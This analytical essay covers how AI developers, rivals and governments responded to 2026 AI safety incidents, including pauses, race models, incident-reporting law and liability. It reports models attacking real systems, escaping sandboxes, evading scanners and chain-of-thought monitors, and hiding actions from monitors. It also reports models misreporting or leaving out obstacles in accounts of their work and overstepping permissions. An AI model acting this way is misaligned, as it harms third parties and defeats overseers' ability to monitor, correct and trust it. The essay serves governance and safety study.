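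Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By then it had found that Claude models had attacked real systems during evaluations. Its later ban on internet access in internal evaluations has a clearer scope and an exit condition, but Anthropic alone decides whether that condition has been met.

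### Eleven days in September

In the September case that OpenAI's monitors caught quickly, a model in training reached the internet after a configuration error on the 20th. The company could have corrected the error and carried on, but it halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

The wider pause was justified even though the incident was minor. In August OpenAI had described network controls designed so that compromising a single job or service would not be enough to reach the internet. A month later, a single configuration error made it possible to reach the internet. OpenAI therefore had good reason to suspect other weaknesses in its systems, and repairing the known one would not reveal them all.

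OpenAI looked for weaknesses by setting teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, cut its frontier training environments off from the internet, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October. It told the public on 23 October.

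OpenAI concluded that the agents had found no route to the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that take some effort or that the monitors would see. A visible route is less dangerous if staff can stop the model quickly, and OpenAI has since described a control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If an alert took 15 minutes, as in September, and staff used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI's rules allow for ruling out a false alarm, the job would stop about 46 minutes after the breach. In July the agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so this would probably have been fast enough, provided that the monitors noticed the breach.

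The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs three weeks after training restarted.

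### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model had regressed in two areas. It was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said this was not one of the models whose training it had paused.

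None of the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework explains this decision. It is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer giving up a finished product because of the model's propensities. The decision was also fairly easy, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and lost only an upgrade. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the base model for later versions.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The new fault may have been much smaller, but outsiders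 cannot tell why one model failed and the other passed unless OpenAI publishes how much regression it will tolerate.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Similar alignment scores for the two models are therefore weaker evidence that they behave similarly in use.

### What would have to be true to resume

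Critics object that OpenAI's condition for resuming development of Critical models is circular. Development stops until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI also writes the standard. Even if the company follows the procedure perfectly, outsiders learn nothing about whether the safeguards are adequate.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Developers mostly use numbers in their frameworks to specify how capable a model must be before they act, not how good the safeguards must be before they resume. The main exception is protection against theft of a model's weights, for which RAND, a research organisation, has defined five security levels. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to these levels, but nothing comparable exists for monitoring or alignment.

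Developers have a reasonable defence of their discretion over when to end a pause. As OpenAI argued after the long-horizon pause, no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a model could meet a published condition and still have an unlisted fault. But a developer can publish a minimum condition and keep the right to demand more before resuming.

OpenAI went some way towards this on 28 September, three days before it resumed training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational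 north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A developer can argue that a model is unable to do the harm in question, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. OpenAI can no longer claim that Astra is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, because its own Critical finding contradicts that. Astra can recognise tests, which makes it harder to show that it is unlikely to try. A safety case for Astra would therefore have to depend mainly on safeguards, and would need evidence like the September attack tests.

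The guidelines include measures that an outsider could check. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof records of what agents did, repeated attacks on the sandbox by partly trained versions of the model, and automatic pauses after serious alerts. OpenAI also recommends "specific blocking thresholds" for models that recognise tests. If published, these thresholds would be a real trigger based on behaviour. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra or to internal use of the long-horizon model.

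Another proposal is to require more evidence to resume than to stop. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who study AI governance, have suggested a scheme of this kind, although it does not specify what counts as adequate for each dangerous capability. In the invented example of the threshold rule, getting from 14% back to the 2% threshold took evidence about eight times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. If the developer may resume only at 1%, the evidence must be about 16 times as likely.

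The stricter bar would keep some harmless models on hold for longer, but it is worth having when the developer chooses and grades the tests and loses money every day until they succeed. If optimism makes the evidence look twice as strong as it is, an apparent ratio of 16 is a true ratio of 8, which is just enough. A developer that accepts an apparent ratio of 8 has a true ratio of 4 and resumes with the probability of danger at about 4%.

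### Who approves the restart

Researchers at Redwood Research have proposed how a company should respond when it first finds evidence that a production model is scheming. They say it should, at minimum, disclose the evidence publicly, stop almost all use of models that are about as capable or more capable, and resume only if independent experts agree that deployment is the company's best way to reduce risk.

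None of the 2026 cases clearly meets that trigger, which the researchers intend for serious attempts to escape or to sabotage research during normal use. The long-horizon model came fairly close. It got out of its sandbox during internal use, but it did so to post a benchmark result and was open about evading the scanner. OpenAI paused that model rather than all comparable ones. Pausing them all over a benchmark result would probably have been an overreaction. OpenAI disclosed the episode only after it had restored access.

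Within OpenAI's own research, the September pause was about as broad as the Redwood proposal, and the public heard about it within days. But OpenAI decided for itself that its repairs were sufficient, without independent approval. Approval would have been the easiest part of the proposal to add, because METR and Redwood had already reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and could have checked the repairs during the 11-day pause or soon after. Even if this had doubled the length of the pause, training would have resumed by mid-October.

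When David Robinson left OpenAI, he argued that culture matters more than rules. The events of the summer partly support him. No rule required staff to let the evaluation continue on 27 June or to restart it on 7 July, and people more worried by what they had seen could have stopped it both times. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra although no written threshold required it to.

Staff are most likely to need a rule when they are busy, the alert looks like the last ten, and a colleague is waiting for results. OpenAI's 30-minute rule helps in that situation, even if the team is careless. Outsiders can also check whether a company followed a published rule, but they mostly have to take the company's word about its culture.

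## How competitors respond to a perceived danger

A developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or move further ahead. If a developer believes a competitor's model is dangerous, it can slow down in case its own models have the same fault, or speed up so that the more careful company leads. Researchers have modelled this choice mathematically, and the leading companies faced it in 2026.

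### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

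A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 minus their "enmity" towards it. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5, so each team values the other's success at 0.5 and its own at 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, its rival can win by lowering its safety to just under 0.4, which gives it almost a 40% chance of success. Losing would give it a 70% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an average of 0.35, so it does better by lowering its safety and winning. The leader can prevent this by reducing its safety to 0.6, where overtaking and losing are both worth 0.3 to its rival. The race then ends in disaster 40% of the time, although neither team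 wanted that.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are more dangerous.

The model's most surprising result is that more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ set to 2, the formulas give a risk of 0% if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

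To see why, suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25%. If it also knows its rival's capability, it lowers its safety level to 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.5, the same knowledge lowers the risk from 5% to zero, because the leader can see that it has time to be careful. On average, this knowledge increases the risk, because it adds more danger in close races than it removes in lopsided ones.

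Halving the enmity in the public case reduces the risk from 42% to 23%, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that developers build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects.

The result about information applies to knowledge of a rival's capability, and does not show that developers should keep quiet about safety problems. But in practice it is hard to disclose one without the other. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability, it gave a safety warning but also told competitors how far it had got.

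### When the leader can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Its "decisiveness" setting determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.3 after safety is subtracted wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 86% at 6, and almost always at 20.

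States have little reason to cut corners when decisiveness is low, because doing so barely improves their chances. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher.

In another version of the race, the loser runs risky tests too. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version fits AI better than the original, since a developer in second place still trains and releases models.

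The historical cases show how beliefs about a rival can cause a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built its own missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

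Emery-Xu and colleagues use one main example for each of four combinations, pairing a large or small gap with public or private information, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Decisiveness is also hard to measure. They suggest that states expecting rapid progress probably believe decisiveness is high. By that measure, it may be high in AI, where leading companies believe they could be close to automating their own research. If so, publishing exact capability scores could make a close race worse.

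### Hurry or restraint

The theory of investment under uncertainty usually favours waiting when a mistake would do severe damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this reasoning fails when the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would harm everyone. Players then race as if the risk did not exist, however large it is. If holding back does not make a catastrophe less likely, a developer that waits faces the same risk and gives up its chance at the advantage.

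A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry, because developing the technology first may make a disaster less likely. A lead can also keep rivals cautious. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a trailing state that is either not very capable or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A long pause by the leader could therefore allow its rival to catch up and start using the technology.

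*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that a rival's behaviour is fixed. Supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper argues that racing sacrifices safety, that its benefits may be overestimated, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Once a developer accounts for these effects, racing may be against its own interest.

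This example uses invented figures to compare the two arguments. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 10% chance. Each developer is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters, so the overall risk is 6%. If the careful developer hurries, its chance of finishing first rises to 70%, but its own system's risk rises to 6% because it has less time for testing. Hurrying therefore raises the overall risk to 7.2%. It would have lowered the overall risk only if the developer had kept its own system's risk below about 4.3%.

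If both systems go into use whichever is first, and their failures are independent, the combined risk is 11.8% without hurrying and 15.4% with it. Hurrying can then improve safety only if the leader can use its lead to stop the rival's system or make it safer.

A developer deciding between speeding up and holding back needs to know whether its systems are safer than its rival's, whether finishing first would keep the rival's system out of use, and how the rival would react. Someone neither company controls should compare the systems, using the same tests and normal safeguards, because every developer is inclined to see itself as the careful one. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, neither company's models were clearly safer in every area. To judge how rivals would react, companies could look at whether competitors bring forward training or releases after one of them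 pauses. A release during a rival's pause is weak evidence of such a reaction, because the developer will usually have started work on the model months earlier.

The evidence is better on whether rivals' models share a fault. Every model that UK AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, and both Claude and OpenAI models attacked real systems during evaluations. For agents that exceed the limits of their task, the evidence supports restraint, because a company that raced ahead would probably be deploying a model with the same fault.

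### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Some developers' safety rules take competitors' actions into account. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

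This is a reasonable rule for misuse. If a hacker can get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, strict filters at OpenAI prevent little harm and mostly inconvenience honest users. Critics of the Fable 5 withdrawal made a similar argument. The rule does not apply to misalignment, because a second misaligned model at another company adds to the danger from the first.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards can fall. If two companies had the same clause and kept to it, neither could undercut the other. But a third company with no such rule could have very low standards, which would let both of them lower theirs almost as far. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met most of the conditions, and the only one outsiders can easily check is whether it made an announcement.

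In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If two closely matched developers both adopted this rule, neither would pause, and a close race is the most dangerous kind in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The defence of the rule is that pausing in a close race lets a less careful company take the lead. This is also the argument for hurrying, and it depends on the same evidence.

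Anthropic's chief executive gives a broader version of this defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

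In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build advanced AI safely, or how the company would find out if it could not. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would not, Anthropic's rivals are not the main obstacle to a pause, and better ways of checking on them would not change his mind.

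They also disagree about whether Anthropic's example improves its rivals' behaviour. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and competitors then copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but points out that Anthropic's pursuit of more powerful AI also encourages others to go faster. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, and that the approach still works to some extent from behind. This weakens the case for staying ahead to influence rivals.

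### The letter and the September pledges

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counts 1,134 signatories at launch, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Willison reports that the number later rose to 1,324.

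The letter asked for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. The letter is good evidence that many employees were worried, but because signing committed nobody to anything, it is weak evidence of what their employers would give up.

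The clearest call for restraint came from OpenAI's main competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

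Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments then seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei did not propose halting training, and he wanted to protect the American lead over China in the meantime. He backed restrictions on advanced chips and action against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

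Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect against misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the July break-in, which mainly involved an unreleased model.

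New releases also continued despite the talk of pacing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, soon after Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI had also interrupted its own work over the summer, so these releases do not show that it took advantage of Anthropic's pause. The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, which is probably too short to show how a rival would respond to a long one.

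### Evaluators as a check on rivals

A company has little reason to match a competitor's restraint if it cannot tell whether the competitor has slowed down. Embedded evaluators could check this, so Amodei treats them as the key step for verifying any commitment to pace development. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The companies were less generous in negotiations than in their announcements. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and METR got its employee-level access.

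OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will work within the company for four months and examine whether:

- training rewarded models for subverting oversight
- demanding tests draw out such behaviour
- models have attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz says that these are the right questions for judging misalignment, and that OpenAI is not allowed to demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

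Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, pointing out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and must approve in advance which models, documents and researchers Transluce can access. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

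The pledge spread from Anthropic to OpenAI almost at once, which supports Amodei's account of a race to the top, but two months later it had become a set of narrower agreements, as evidence for the critics. For a rival deciding whether to match a pause, however, the most useful information is whether training has stopped, which is simpler than anything in Apollo's assessment. An evaluator with continuing access to computing records could confirm this without learning how the model works. An assessment that ends after four months cannot give that assurance about later runs.

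### Open-weight models a few months behind

A slowdown by the leading American companies would not bind developers who publish their models' weights. UK AISI estimates that recent Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A closed developer that withholds a dangerous hacking capability can therefore expect others to release something similar within months, without enforceable safeguards.

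The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones hardly matters for an 11-day pause, but it matters a great deal for Amodei's hope of gaining an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If closed developers made no progress for a year and open-weight developers kept up their pace, the open models would catch up around the middle of that year and then move ahead.

That may overstate the problem, because the open-weight developers might not keep up their pace. Some of them use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they depend heavily on new frontier models, a slowdown at the frontier would slow them too. Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, though Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Estimating how much time a slowdown would gain requires knowing how much of the open-weight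 developers' progress depends on the companies they follow.

A lead of a few months over open-weight models can still be valuable. Defenders can use the withheld model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have anything comparable, and researchers can study a fault before it appears in open-weight models, which nobody can recall. One developer's restraint can limit misuse only until those models catch up. That is a weaker reason not to fix a misaligned model, because leaving it in service would add to whatever harm the open-weight models do.

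### Pausing together

Rivals would have less to fear from pausing if they all paused at once, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett call coordinated pausing. A developer that found a dangerous behaviour would have to stop the relevant work and tell its competitors enough for them to look for the same fault. Those competitors would then hold back comparable models until someone had found the cause and checked the fix.

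Whether an alarm about one model justifies pausing a rival's depends on how likely the rival's model is to share the fault. In the earlier invented example, a model had a 14% chance of being dangerous, and the threshold for restricting it was about 2%. Suppose a rival's model has a 30% chance of sharing the fault if the fault is real. Its chance of being dangerous from this fault alone is then about 4%, so the rival should pause too. If the chance of sharing the fault is only 10%, the result is 1.4%, which justifies a lighter measure such as closer monitoring. The scheme also needs an independent check on alarms, because a developer that had fallen behind could benefit from raising a false one.

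Antitrust law is an obstacle because companies that agree to delay their products are restricting competition. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, asks the agencies to protect more kinds of information sharing between companies, but such a general reform would not be enough. Its examples of clearly harmless sharing involve data that is aggregated, anonymised or shared only after a long enough delay, whereas a useful warning about a dangerous model has to identify the system and arrive quickly. Permission to share information also would not allow companies to agree on a pause.

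The race models give companies another reason to be careful about what they share. If a warning includes benchmark scores, a close rival learns exactly how close it is. A warning that describes the behaviour, the conditions in which it appeared and how to detect it would be nearly as useful for safety and reveal less about the company's position in the race. An outside evaluator could pass on that description without the scores.

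A pause would be harder to verify than an ordinary industry agreement. In July OpenAI itself overlooked a running version of the research model it was trying to shut down, and a competitor could not have found it from outside. Each company would need evaluators inside it with authority to tell the others whether the work had stopped. A government could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the pause itself, since the companies would not have to agree to it, but it would need the same evaluators.

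## How governments respond, and whose interests that serves

A government has to learn that something has gone wrong before it can order a pause, and AI companies hold most of the evidence. California, New York and the European Union therefore require developers to report serious incidents. But reporting an incident gives investigators a reason to examine the company. The companies that warn most loudly about AI may also gain from the rules that follow.

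### What developers must report

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about, which means that one incident contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage

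The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must occur outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, and must show that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition with a shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, specifies the deadline in days.

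| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Reportable | The four kinds of incident above | The same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
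| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Under the code, from 2 days (infrastructure) to 15, with 5 for cybersecurity breaches |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
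| Developer's own systems | Covered | Covered, if the model has a link to New York | Largely exempt before release |

In both states the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much depends on the definition. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident disclosed by the leading companies caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. The break-in could therefore qualify only as the fourth kind of incident. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their actions, but they were reasoning about how to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that this differs from deceiving the developer, and a regulator could reply that the scorer is one of the developer's controls. OpenAI's long-horizon model, which disguised an attempt to get past a security scanner during internal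 use, comes closer to the definition, although it told its user what it was doing.

The deadlines would have made little difference. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and told the public the next day. A report would have been due on 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the European code and 4 August in California. Outsiders did not know about the earlier warnings, such as the message board that one of OpenAI's teams noticed in May. The board had hurt nobody and the agents' notes were not hidden, so neither state's law would have required a report. A duty to report near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox, would have been far more useful.

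Both states have a second requirement that might catch such problems. Large developers must submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these cover only what the company decided to assess. California lets the developer choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the regulator must agree to it.

Europe's regulatory gap is wider. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times finding that it was unclear whether the AI Act covered the Hugging Face breach, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. Of the two models involved, only GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, so the EU's best claim to jurisdiction is over the model that played the smaller part in the breach.

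### What Washington did after July

Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill in the House. It would require developers to build their models so that the government could shut them down, a columnist reports in Mint. According to Parekh, neither that bill nor a bipartisan bill from April on safety testing attracted enough support. The chairman of the House committee responsible said in September that a vote on AI legislation probably would not come until 2027.

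A government power to order a shutdown would not have helped in July, because nobody in government knew the agents were loose. It would matter in a longer emergency, if a developer refused to act or could not agree internally on what to do. Even then, the order would stop only the copies the company knew were running.

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". The accord also endorses independent auditors and work on models' unintended behaviour. President Trump called it morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable.

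Ten days later, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, declared that companies must disclose incidents and repair the damage as a national security obligation. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was meant to fill in a practice form and looked for the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. The task force's statement did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process only after it had announced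 the obligation. Three federal agencies have also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

The Federal Trade Commission has more legal force because it can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, the subpoenas demand records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and the agency also intends to question executives under oath. Under consumer law, a company that advertised careful testing while ignoring alarms may have deceived its customers, but it is harder to describe the theft of Hugging Face's data as a harm to people who use ChatGPT.

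The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the task force's stated targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. These targets largely leave out models that cause harm without any criminal involvement.

The European Commission can demand documents from developers and fine those that refuse. Parekh reports that the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and that in September the commissioners were still debating whether tougher rules would only lose Europe business if no one else adopted them.

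### California's lawsuit

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI soon after and sued on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by using an insecure environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its precautions. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants $2,500 per violation and an order forcing OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments.

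If a court counted one violation for each of the "80 known incidents" that Bonta mentions, the penalty would be $200,000. The order matters much more, because a judge would then decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which OpenAI now decides for itself.

The main dispute is whether the break-in reflects a failure at OpenAI or a problem across the industry. Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth before safety. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The remedy would fall on OpenAI if Bonta is right, but on the whole industry, including OpenAI's competitors, through regulation if OpenAI is right. Both have some evidence. The decision to restart the evaluation in July was OpenAI's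 own failure, but Claude models also attacked real systems during tests, so the tendency is not unique to OpenAI's models. A court can hold OpenAI responsible for the restart without deciding whether its models are unusual.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under ordinary negligence law the victim has to show that the company was careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares strict liability to the law on keeping a tiger, whose owner is responsible for anyone it hurts. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, has similarly suggested that developers should be liable for the damage if their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks.

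Making a developer pay for all the damage is attractive because, under the threshold rule, it would lower the developer's threshold to society's. In the earlier invented example, the threshold would fall from 17%, when the developer bore only a tenth of the possible loss, to 2%. Nobody would have to write a detailed safety standard or prove what the engineers should have known.

Strict liability works less well as the damage grows. A company worth $200 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a fifth of it. If it expects to pay only a fifth, its threshold in the example is 9%. Strict liability is therefore better suited to break-ins like July's than to the catastrophes that worry people most, unless insurance or a required reserve covers the rest.

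Kahn also warns that it could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor, update or withdraw the copies, so it would be liable for conduct it cannot stop. The second risk presumably arises because a company that must pay for what its customers' agents do may prefer to run the service itself.

### When reporting an incident invites a lawsuit

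Suppose a developer finds an incident that nobody outside knows about, and reporting it would lead to investigations and lawsuits costing $5 million. If the developer stays silent, there is a one in five chance that someone finds out. It would then pay the same $5 million plus California's maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report. Staying silent therefore costs $1.2 million on average, less than a quarter of the cost of reporting. The two would cost the same if the fine were $20 million, or if the chance of discovery were five in six.

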